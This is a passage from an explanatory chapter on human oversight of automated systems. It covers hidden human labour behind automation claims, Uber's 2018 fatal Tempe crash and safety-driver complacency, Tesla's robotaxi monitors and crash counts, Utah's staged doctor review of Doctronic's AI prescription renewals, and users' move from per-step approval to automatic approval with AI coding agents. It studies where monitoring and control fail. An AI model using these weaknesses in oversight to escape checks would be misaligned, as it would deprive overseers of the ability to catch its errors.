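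The defence holds only if the company discloses that people do part of the work. A shopper may want to know who can see the video of their visit, or who is typing in their address. Investors need to know because paying a worker for every order makes a company's costs rise with its sales, while a company with working software can grow more cheaply. A company can disclose the human work and still keep its methods confidential.

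The share of work done by people must also fall. If it does not, the company is selling a human service with some software attached. That can be a good business, but the company cannot call the labour temporary. At Presto's pilot sites, the share of orders that relied on human agents fell from 100% to about 70%, but most other sites still used agents for every order more than a year after launch. According to the SEC, Nate made almost no progress between February 2020 and June 2021. Kumar's description of heavy labelling in Amazon's early large shops would fit a falling share, but outsiders cannot check this without yearly figures.

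An automation rate can provide that check if it measures the share of real orders that the system completes without help from anyone, wherever they work and whoever employs them. The company should report the rate separately for each version of the software and use the same definition every year. It should count training work separately, since a sale is no less automatic if someone labels it after the receipt has gone out. Companies may be reluctant to publish such numbers, and robotaxi firms have refused to say how often remote staff help their cars. Presto's filing of December 2023, two years after the company first advertised its automation rate, came fairly close to this standard. It separated the pilot from the original version, and off-site agents from restaurant staff.

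## The safety driver: Uber's fatal test in 2018 and Tesla's in-car monitors

A safety driver in a test car watches a system that usually works, and has to notice the rare error and brake or steer before it does harm. Unlike Presto's agents, who had work to do on every order, the driver may have nothing to do for an hour and then have two or three seconds to prevent a death. At 45 miles per hour, the car travels 66 feet for each second the driver takes to notice and respond.

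### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a lit road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's recorded data and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

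The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. It had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, on a route that Uber's test cars had covered some 50,000 times. One operator sat behind the wheel. The sensors first detected Herzberg from about 350 feet away, but the software kept changing its classification of her:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
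|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
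| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its path |

The software predicted an object's movement from its earlier positions and from a typical goal for its type. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally continue along the lane. But whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, so it never built up a record of Herzberg moving steadily across the road. It also had no default goal for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, so it could have predicted her path only by tracking her continuously as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

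At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds it could no longer do so, and the situation met Uber's definition of an emergency because avoiding a collision required harder or more abrupt braking than the system's limits allowed. The system then suppressed braking for one second, without alerting the operator. Uber had designed this pause to prevent violent manoeuvres after false alarms. It gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over.

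When the pause ended, the system could use its maximum braking only if that would prevent the collision, not just to make it less severe. Maximum braking would not have prevented this one, so the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently 0.2 seconds before impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

The standard Volvo had its own collision warning and emergency braking, but Uber's cars switched these off in automated mode because Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, which favours its product. But a track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation,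 also found that a standard XC90 either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

### The operator

Uber told operators to watch the road and the system, with their hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake. They were also supposed to record unusual events on a tablet. Uber expected them to intervene only if a collision was imminent, not just because the software had misclassified something.

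That instruction left the driver little time to act. The Volvo needed about 2.1 seconds of full braking to stop from 44 miles per hour. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver might first have noticed Herzberg 3.9 seconds before impact, as the car came out of a curve, and could have stopped in time by braking within 1.9 seconds. The driver would have had to act before the software detected an emergency, so one who waited to see whether the car would brake could have run out of time.

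The operator in Tempe was not watching the road. Her phone records show that a television programme was streaming throughout the trip, and a camera in the car recorded where she looked. For 34% of the time the car was moving, she was looking at the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The final glance began six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds after.

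She told investigators that she had been using the tablet, but its data showed no interaction near the time of the crash. The investigators found no sign that fatigue or drugs had affected her, although nobody gave her the drug test that Uber's policy required.

The NTSB called the safety driver's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. She had often seen the system work, having completed the same route 73 times in automated mode. On her first lap that evening, on the same street, she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight and nothing went wrong.

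Complacency may explain why the driver thought it was safe to watch a programme, but watching it was unlike the involuntary lapses in Mackworth's vigilance experiments, because she had placed the phone in the console before the drive began. Training cannot remove the limits of human attention, but a company can check whether its drivers are using their phones.

### A safeguard that Uber did not measure

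Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road from the driver's seat, while the other sat beside them and recorded events on a laptop. Uber then gave both tasks to one person, saying that a new tablet made recording simple enough and that the change let it run more cars. But the operator now had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and no colleague was there to spot a hazard or notice the operator using a phone.

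The NTSB found that every Uber test car already had a camera facing the driver, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Through these few checks, Uber still caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of the operator in the Tempe crash. She had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

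Uber therefore didn't know how much of the time its operators were watching the road. It could have sampled its existing recordings to measure how often and for how long they looked away. It could also have measured reaction times by staging a fault after an hour of uneventful driving on the closed course, where trainees already faced motorised pedestrian dummies. These measurements would have shown whether it was reasonable to suppress braking for a second and rely on a person to act.

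In the 18 months before the fatal crash in Tempe, Uber's test cars were in 37 crashes and incidents while in automated mode. In 33 of these, another vehicle hit the test car. This suggested that Uber's cars rarely caused crashes, but it did not show how well operators would respond when a car was about to cause one.

Uber changed much of this before it resumed testing on public roads in December 2018. It again put two people in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also removed the pause before emergency braking and kept Volvo's safety systems on. In the company's own simulation, the revised software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the crash. Uber limited the new tests to a one-mile loop in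 Pittsburgh at up to 25 miles per hour.

### Who was responsible

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency. It also named Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

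This order of causes is debatable. The NTSB itself wrote that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. If so, a company that relies on one unchecked person should expect some operators to stop watching eventually. But the operator broke a clear rule, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive one would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Even so, only the company could have made the next operator's lapse less dangerous.

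The NTSB asked Uber to finish setting up a formal safety management system. It asked federal regulators to require a safety report from every company testing on public roads, and to check that each company's plans included adequate monitoring of operators. It also recommended that Arizona have experts review a company's safety plan before granting a permit. In 2018, the state required a company to submit a written statement about its vehicles only if it tested them without anyone in the car. Like Uber, Arizona treated having an operator in the car as a safeguard without checking what the operator did.

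Only the operator was prosecuted. Arizona prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber, but a grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

### Tesla's monitors

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025. Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis Failing To Adhere To Basic Austin Traffic* (2025) reports that the service began with about a dozen Model Y cars, each with a human observer in the front seat. Tesla called these employees safety monitors, and they normally sat on the passenger side. Passengers paid a small fare.

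Tesla's monitors were test supervisors with less control over the car than Uber's operators. They had no steering wheel or pedals in front of them, but passengers' videos from the first weeks show them stopping cars with a button on the central screen. Stopping may be enough if a car is about to reverse into a van, but it's less useful if the car has drifted into oncoming traffic, where it could make things worse. Tesla later moved monitors to the driver's seat for trips that used highways.

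Tesla began to withdraw the monitors in Austin on 22 January 2026, but the process took months. In August, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the whole fleet there appeared to be running without them. The evidence came from a website that tracks the cars, and outsiders had to infer from sightings whether Tesla had finished removing the monitors. The website's founder described two weeks of observations to The Verge, according to *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (IT之家, 2026).

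On 3 September, Tesla put dozens of its two-seat Cybercabs on Austin's streets. The cars have no steering wheel or brake pedal (San Angelo LIVE!, *Tesla Launches Steering Wheel-Free Cybercabs in Austin*, 2026). Tesla can put an employee back behind the wheel of a Model Y that performs badly, but an employee in a Cybercab could at most stop the car or call for help.

Tesla had not removed people everywhere by late 2026. It launched a ride service in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2025 with employees in the driver's seat, and in November 2026 it still could not offer paid driverless rides in California, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026).

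### Crashes with and without a monitor

Companies must report crashes involving automated driving systems to the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Motorhead, a newsletter critical of Tesla, counted the company's robotaxi crash reports from July 2025 to September 2026 and found 19 crashes with a monitor in the car and 24 without one. Remote employees were driving the car in five of the 43 crashes.

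These totals do not show that removing the monitors made the cars more dangerous, because we would also have to know how many miles the cars drove with and without them. Motorhead reports nearly two million driverless miles through September 2026, which works out to about one crash per 80,000 miles, but gives no equivalent figure for cars with monitors.

Motorhead regards the driverless record as getting worse, because crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September. Mileage grew quickly too. On 22 July, Tesla claimed more than 380,000 unsupervised miles, as Compton (2026), in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*, reported. By early September the figure was one million, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*. These figures allow a rough comparison:

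| Period | Driverless crashes | Approximate driverless miles | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the end of July 2026 | 9 | 380,000 | 42,000 |
| August and September 2026 | 15 | 1.6 million | 107,000 |

The first row leaves out the miles driven in the last nine days of July, which the second row includes. Correcting for this would narrow the gap but probably not reverse it. On these numbers, crashes became less frequent per mile even though the monthly total rose. With so few crashes, a few more or fewer would change the rates considerably.

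Tesla claimed "zero notable incidents" in those 380,000 miles in its July summary, but Motorhead counted six driverless crashes in May and June alone. Both can be true only if Tesla considered none of the six notable.

The reports also cover very different events. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* describes a September 2026 incident in Dallas in which a car drove over a pothole at about 29 miles per hour, and one of its two passengers later said they had sought medical care. The report classes this as a minor injury with hospitalisation. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) gives the Cybercab's total as eight crashes by mid-November, but that number also means little without mileage and a description of each crash.

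Even with perfect mileage data, a crash rate recorded with monitors in the cars measures the software and the person together, so it leaves out the crashes that monitors prevented. Before withdrawing monitors, a company needs to know how often they stopped the car and what would have happened otherwise, which it can estimate by replaying each intervention in a simulator. Tesla has not published these numbers, so outsiders cannot tell whether the cars were ready to drive without monitors in January 2026.

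### Test or deployment

Tesla's Austin service looked like a finished product because customers paid fares, but also like a trial because an employee watched for errors. SAE's levels do not show which it was, because they describe a car's design, not who supervises it.

A better way to decide is to ask what would happen without the monitor. If the company relies on the monitor to prevent crashes, it is still testing the driving software, even if passengers pay. If the car is safe enough alone and the monitor is there to reassure passengers or satisfy a licensing rule, the company has deployed the software. Tesla's monitors could stop the car, which suggests that Tesla relied on them to prevent crashes, though only Tesla knows how much. A company that is still testing its software should tell passengers that they are taking part in a trial.

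Charging a fare can also affect the trial by giving the company a reason to add cars and cut staff before the evidence supports it. But a company may cut staff early even without fares. Uber's rides in its test cars had been free, and it still removed the second operator to run more cars.

### Where the rules draw the line

California separates testing from deployment by law. The NTSB described its three permits as they stood in 2019:

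| Permit | Who watches the car | Holders in January 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | A trained operator in the car, who is driving or actively monitoring | 62 |
| Driverless testing | Nobody in the car, but staff monitor its status continuously from a distance | 1 (Waymo) |
| Deployment | No test operator, because the vehicle is in public use | 0 |

A company needed to test under controlled conditions before it could get either testing permit, and the requirements were stricter for driverless testing. Companies testing with a driver could not charge passengers, so a paid service like the one Tesla opened in Austin could not have counted as testing under those rules. A company that wants to carry paying passengers also needs permission from a second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission.

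The advantage of this arrangement is that a company must apply to the state to remove the driver, and the state can ask for more evidence. However, the NTSB noted that no one had comprehensively studied whether any state's rules made testing safer. Pennsylvania's guidance dealt more directly with the supervisor's limits. For tests above 25 miles per hour, it asked for either a second person in the front or extra training for a single operator. The state's permit was not legally required, but all six companies testing there had obtained one.

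Texas had no comparable permit stages when Tesla started. New rules in 2026 require licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). The rules followed incidents in which robotaxis blocked emergency crews. The licensing law, which the state passed in 2025, covers commercial services without a human driver, so a company could stay outside it by using a driver, even one who pays little attention.

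Federal approval, by contrast, concerns the vehicle's equipment. In July 2026 NHTSA allowed Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, to charge for rides in vehicles without steering wheels once it has state and local permission. ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) reports a limit of 2,500 vehicles over two years. NHTSA's proposed rule to allow robotaxis without brake pedals was still pending at the end of July.

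Permission to leave out a steering wheel does not mean the software has been found to drive well. NHTSA's administrator said in July that the agency was still creating performance requirements for automated vehicles. Even so, approving these vehicles removes a fallback that every earlier stage of testing relied on, because nobody on board can take over the driving.

### Why disengagement reports compare firms poorly

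California's rules also produced the best-known public measure of test supervision. Companies that tested with a driver had to report each year how often their systems disengaged, meaning that automated driving ended because the driver took over or the system handed back control. Journalists and investors used the reports to rank companies by miles per disengagement, a form of intervention rate that has several weaknesses for comparing firms.

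A company can report fewer disengagements without improving its software. The NTSB cites Koopman and a colleague, Beth Osyk, who argue that the reporting requirement may encourage a developer to let its system drive closer to its limits before disengaging. A more cautious developer, whose system hands over control whenever one of several safety checks fails, will report more disengagements.

Instructions to drivers have the same effect. Suppose two companies each test identical software for 100,000 miles on the same streets. One tells its drivers to take over whenever they are in doubt, and reports 100 disengagements. The other tells them to wait for clear danger, and reports 10. The second company's software appears ten times better, even though it is the same and the tests were riskier. In practice, companies also test on different roads, and a thousand miles in a busy city centre may contain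 more difficult situations than a thousand on quiet suburban streets.

A simple count of takeovers also mixes serious errors with trivial ones. Uber's tablet gave operators two buttons to press after a takeover, one for potentially hazardous situations and one for takeovers that involved no hazard. A public report would be more useful if it counted the two separately and estimated how many of the hazardous cases would have ended in a crash without the takeover.

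The most serious weakness of disengagement counts is that a driver who isn't watching rarely intervenes. The operator did not take over once in the 19 minutes before the Tempe crash, which would look like good software on a disengagement report. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, which switched off the automated system, so a simple count would record Herzberg's death as a single driver takeover.

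## Doctors who check the first cases: automated prescription renewals in Utah

A doctor who checks an AI's prescription before it reaches the pharmacy has an easier job than a safety driver. The doctor has time to think, and no prescription goes out without the doctor's approval, so the doctor is a gate. In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which an AI chatbot run by the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. Doctors approve a limited number of renewals first, and if the results are good, the AI then issues them without waiting for a doctor. Medical Economics (2026) reported that state officials described this as the first state-approved programme to let an AI legally take part in such decisions.

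### The waiver and who is liable

State and federal laws reserve prescribing for licensed professionals. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, created in 2024, can agree with the relevant regulator to waive a state rule for one company for a limited time. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is, despite its title, the contract that both sides signed in October 2025. For twelve months, the state's licensing division would take no action against Doctronic for letting software authorise renewals, as long as the company kept to the contract's terms. The waiver does not cover federal law.

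The division also agreed not to pursue doctors just for being the named prescriber on these renewals. Every prescription carries a licensed doctor's name, even in the later phases, when no doctor reads it before it goes out. Doctronic must therefore tell pharmacists that an AI produced the renewal.

Patients keep their right to sue, but Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, as they stood in late October, bar companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm. Companies must also insure themselves against errors by the AI or set aside their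 own money for claims.

### A patient's path through the system

The AI can renew 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). It cannot start a new drug or change a dose. The list excludes controlled substances and injections, and the state later removed butalbital and flecainide.

A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the label and checks it against Surescripts, a network with records of what pharmacies have dispensed. The chatbot then asks what the drug is for and whether it is working, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent health changes. If the answers fit its guidelines, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days.

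A case goes to a doctor if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if the information conflicts, or if the AI detects a possible complication. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can send any renewal back to a doctor. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video.

### Which 250 cases?

Press coverage of the launch said that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs. The signed contract required doctors to review renewals only for the first 250 patients in total, whatever drugs they took. By late October 2026, the state had changed the terms, which now match the press coverage. Each group of medications moves to the next phase separately, once Doctronic has filled 250 prescriptions in that group.

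Utah uses similar phases elsewhere. The Utah Department of Commerce requires a doctor to review the first 250 requests in a separate pilot of psychiatric refills by a company called Legion Health. Nolla Health's app, which the state approved for mild acne in September 2026, goes further than renewals because its AI starts treatments, though only with creams and other products for the skin. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives its phases:

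| What the doctor does | Doctronic, renewals | Nolla Health, new acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each prescription before it goes out | First 250 patients; now 250 prescriptions per medication group | First 100 patients |
| Reviews every prescription afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | 500 patients, with daily reviews |
| Reviews a sample afterwards | 5–10% each month | A weekly sample |

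After the first 250 cases, the office must still approve the move to the next phase. The 250 is only a sample size, and an exit criterion also needs a required result. The contract names several measures, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark for any of them. The office's general guidance is stricter and describes a numeric agreement rate that a clinical AI ordinarily has to reach before supervision is relaxed.

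### What the reviewers found

In May, the state published results from the first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they asked for more information and a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

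This procedure can only raise the agreement rate. A second doctor could overturn the first doctor's objection, but no second doctor checked the renewals that the first had approved. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. A fairer test would give a second doctor a random mix of approved and disputed cases, without showing what the AI or the first doctor had decided. The state has since begun an independent evaluation.

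*Healthcare AI*, a State of Utah slide deck for the state medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That is encouraging, but two doctors can agree and both be wrong, especially if neither has seen a relevant test result.

Reviewers also considered 31% of the AI's clinical escalations to doctors overcautious. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more cases. This would help patients, but the tuned system would approve a kind of case that the earlier version sent to doctors. Doctronic's existing record of approvals does not include such cases, so doctors would need to review them afresh.

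About three months into the pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk in its disagreements with doctors as "minor-to-moderate" at worst. Outside testers found possible weaknesses in how the system handled deliberate attempts to trick it. The office did not yet have robust evidence that patients benefited, because it had left most measurements of benefit for later phases.

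After seven months the pilot was still in its first phase. The twelve-month contract ended in October 2026, and Doctronic could continue only if the office extended it.

### The doctors' objections

On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state asking it to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of the agreement only after it was in place. "It is imperative that professionals with medical backgrounds review all proposals," they wrote, as quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*.

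The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that several medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch, and that it was already safe because a doctor reviewed every renewal. The second argument holds only for the first phase, and the board was worried about the later phases, in which the AI is meant to authorise renewals by itself.

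Other doctors shared the concern. In *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, Perrone (2026) reported that the five-member board overseeing the programme was made up of AI specialists, none of them doctors. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania told Perrone that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to something that is not human. He did not oppose AI prescribing, but wanted it to meet standards like those for doctors. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the medical board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. The office has since set up a working group with the medical board, which now comments on new proposals.

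Critics also objected that the AI works without a patient's full health record. Surescripts shows which drugs a pharmacy dispensed, but it does not reliably show a kidney test, a blood pressure reading, a recent pregnancy or a hospital letter that stopped the drug. In its May memo, the office accepted that this information matters most in chronic disease, which the pilot treats, but pointed out that many ordinary renewals are made with no more information. Clinicians covering for a colleague often approve queues of requests with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorisation.

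The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book a free video appointment, without requiring either. By one estimate, 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so a requirement could exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help. The office proposed stricter checks for some riskier drugs. Patients on the blood thinner apixaban, for example, would answer questions about bleeding before each refill and see a doctor at about 90 days for a review that included kidney function. This seems inconsistent with the memo's assurance that the drug list excludes anything that needs routine laboratory monitoring.

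### What 250 clean cases would prove

Suppose doctors review 250 independent renewals and find no errors. The AI may still make some, since a system with a low error rate can get through 250 cases by luck. If the error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − *p*)^250. That chance is about 5% when *p* is 1.2% and lower when *p* is higher, so statisticians call 1.2% the 95% upper bound on the error rate. The "rule of three" is a shortcut that estimates this bound by dividing 3 by the number of cases (3 ÷ 250 = 1.2%).

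This assumes that the reviewers notice every error. If they catch only 70%, the bound rises to 1.2% ÷ 0.7, or about 1.7%. At 100,000 renewals a year, a perfect score in the first phase would then be consistent with up to 1,700 wrong renewals annually.

For about 3% of the renewals Doctronic recommended, which would be roughly 8 in 250, neither doctor accepted the recommendation. If all 8 were errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be nearly 6%. Some of the disputed renewals may have been harmless, so this is not an estimate of Doctronic's error rate, but it shows why a pilot needs a pass mark as well as a set number of cases.

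Changing the requirement from 250 cases in total to 250 per medication group gives a much lower upper bound for each group. The contract sorts its drugs into at least nine groups, such as heart drugs, eye drops and mental health drugs. If the original 250 cases had been spread evenly over nine groups, each would have had about 28, and a clean run of 28 gives an upper bound of about 10%. A clean run of 250 lowers the bound to 1.2%, but a rarely requested group may take years to reach 250 cases.

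Counting prescriptions instead of patients can also overstate the sample size. Doctronic says that many patients come back almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. If the AI has misunderstood someone's kidney disease, it may get all three renewals wrong, so they are not three independent tests. In the extreme case where 250 prescriptions come from 100 patients and the AI gets either all or none of each patient's renewals right, the effective sample is 100 and the bound is 3%. The original contract avoided this problem by counting patients.

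### Rare harms and different patients

Even an attentive reviewer cannot catch a harm that does not occur in the sample. Suppose one renewal in 2,000 leads to a serious bleed. There is an 88% chance that 250 cases will include no such renewal, but a service with 100,000 renewals a year would cause about 50 serious bleeds annually. Reviewers would need about 6,000 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The bleed may also happen weeks after the doctor has approved the renewal, so reviewers who look only at the decision would not learn of it.

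Reviewers miss some errors because they have the same information as the AI. If a hospital stopped a drug last week and the record has not reached Doctronic, the AI and the doctor may both approve the renewal. Reviewers catch almost none of these errors, and reviewing more cases in the same way does not help.

The mix of patients may also change, since the people who try a new chatbot first may be younger or healthier than those who come later. The office acknowledges that it does not know how Doctronic's users select themselves. Suppose the AI makes errors in 0.5% of renewals for patients with simple needs and 4% for patients who take many drugs. If the second group makes up a tenth of users, the overall error rate is 0.85%. If it grows to four tenths, the rate rises to 1.9% with no change in the software. Doctronic also hopes to add drugs, including some injections for diabetes, and the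 first 250 cases provide no evidence about those drugs.

### What later checks can add

In the second phase of the contract, doctors review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after the AI has issued it. Fierce Healthcare instead describes a 10% sample. If all 1,250 cases in the first two phases were independent and free of errors, the upper bound on the error rate would fall to 0.24%. But a doctor who finds a mistake in this phase may have to call a patient who is already taking the pills.

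The third phase's monthly sample of 5–10% is better for detecting changes in the error rate than for finding rare harms. If the AI issued 10,000 renewals a month, a 5% sample would contain 500. If the error rate rose from 1% to 3%, the expected number of errors in the sample would rise from 5 to 15, which a reviewer should notice within a month or two. A harm that occurs in one renewal in 2,000 would appear in the sample only about once every four months, and about 20 patients would have been affected by then.

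Doctronic could catch more errors with the same number of reviews by sampling more heavily from renewals where errors are likely, such as those for older patients with many prescriptions, those for newly added drugs and those issued just after a software update. It could also follow patients for several months and compare their hospital admissions with those of similar people who renewed through a clinic, which would help detect errors that doctors cannot see in the AI's notes.

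### Silent trials

A developer can also collect evidence before the AI's output reaches any patient. In a silent trial, the system processes live cases while doctors treat the patients as usual, without seeing its recommendations. Researchers then compare those recommendations with the doctors' decisions and, ideally, with the patients' outcomes.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a silent trial of a model that predicts whether a swollen kidney in an infant is caused by an obstruction. The measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above one without it. The model had scored 0.90 on earlier data, but in the silent trial it scored 0.50, no better than chance. The new patients differed in age and in which kidney was affected, and the format of the images had changed. After the researchers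 corrected for these differences, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial patients. No doctor had seen the predictions, so the failure affected nobody's treatment.

Doctronic's contract cites a study that compared the AI with doctors in 500 urgent-care video consultations. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of them, and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. The study was not a silent trial of renewals, and diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether a long-term drug is still suitable. Doctronic's two founders co-wrote it.

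A silent trial of renewals could run in an ordinary clinic. Patients would answer the chatbot's questions when they asked for a refill, the clinic's doctors would handle the request as usual, and nobody would act on the AI's recommendation. The doctors' decisions would be independent of the AI, unlike those of reviewers who start from its recommendation. Because the clinic already handles these requests, the trial could cover thousands of cases with little extra work for doctors.

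In a silent trial, a doctor's decision may be a poor standard for judging the AI. If clinicians approve a queue of refills after a quick glance, as the office's memo describes, an AI could match them closely by approving nearly everything. Other doctors would need to examine the disagreements and a sample of the agreements in more detail. A silent trial also cannot show whether patients answer a chatbot as carefully when they know no doctor will read their answers.

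The doctor's role changes at each step. In a silent trial, the doctor's decision is the yardstick for judging the AI's, and the AI has no effect on care. In Utah's first phase, the doctor is a gate, and a careless approval can let an error reach the patient. Once the AI issues renewals by itself, a fallback doctor sees only the cases that the AI, a patient or a pharmacist escalates, while others check past renewals. If the AI is wrong but finds nothing unusual, and nobody else objects, the renewal goes straight to the pharmacy.

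## From approving each step to watching: people who use AI coding agents

A Utah doctor who checks a renewal makes one decision about one patient, while a programmer using an AI coding agent may have to approve dozens or hundreds of small actions a day, usually in the middle of other work. Most of these actions are harmless, and users approve nearly all of them. Many users eventually turn off the approval requests.

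A coding agent is a language model that can use tools to act on a computer. If a programmer tells it to fix a failing test, it may read the relevant files, plan a change, edit the code and run the test again. It uses the result of each action to choose the next, and continues until it finishes, gets stuck or has to ask for something.

Companies differ on which actions need permission. Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked by default before running a command or changing a file. OpenAI's Codex does most of its work in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands. It has to ask only when a task needs something outside the sandbox, such as internet access.

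While the agent needs permission to act, the user is a gate, and the agent waits if they are away. Once the user turns on automatic approval, the agent continues without waiting, and the user becomes an overseer. In Claude Code, users can make this change with one keyboard shortcut, whereas Utah's doctors can step back only with the state's approval. Users can also correct the agent in advance by writing standing rules, such as one that always lets it run the test suite.

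### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) describes how people move from approving each step to watching. The researchers analysed complete Claude Code sessions and nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. Privacy rules kept them from reading the underlying data, so a Claude model classified it.

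Users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic concluded that new users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

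The agent also stopped by itself. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35% of its stops. Only 11% were to get approval or confirmation before an action. These stops help when the agent detects that it is uncertain, but it will not ask if it has confidently misunderstood the task.

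Most turns are too short for attention to be a problem; the median is about 45 seconds. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. That is longer than the half-hour that people in Mackworth's experiments could keep watch.

Experience may not fully explain the differences between new and experienced users. People who reach 750 sessions have chosen to keep using the product heavily, and may have supervised it differently from the start. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Because Claude Code asked about every action by default, some of the move to automatic approval may just be people changing a setting they never liked.

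### Approval fatigue

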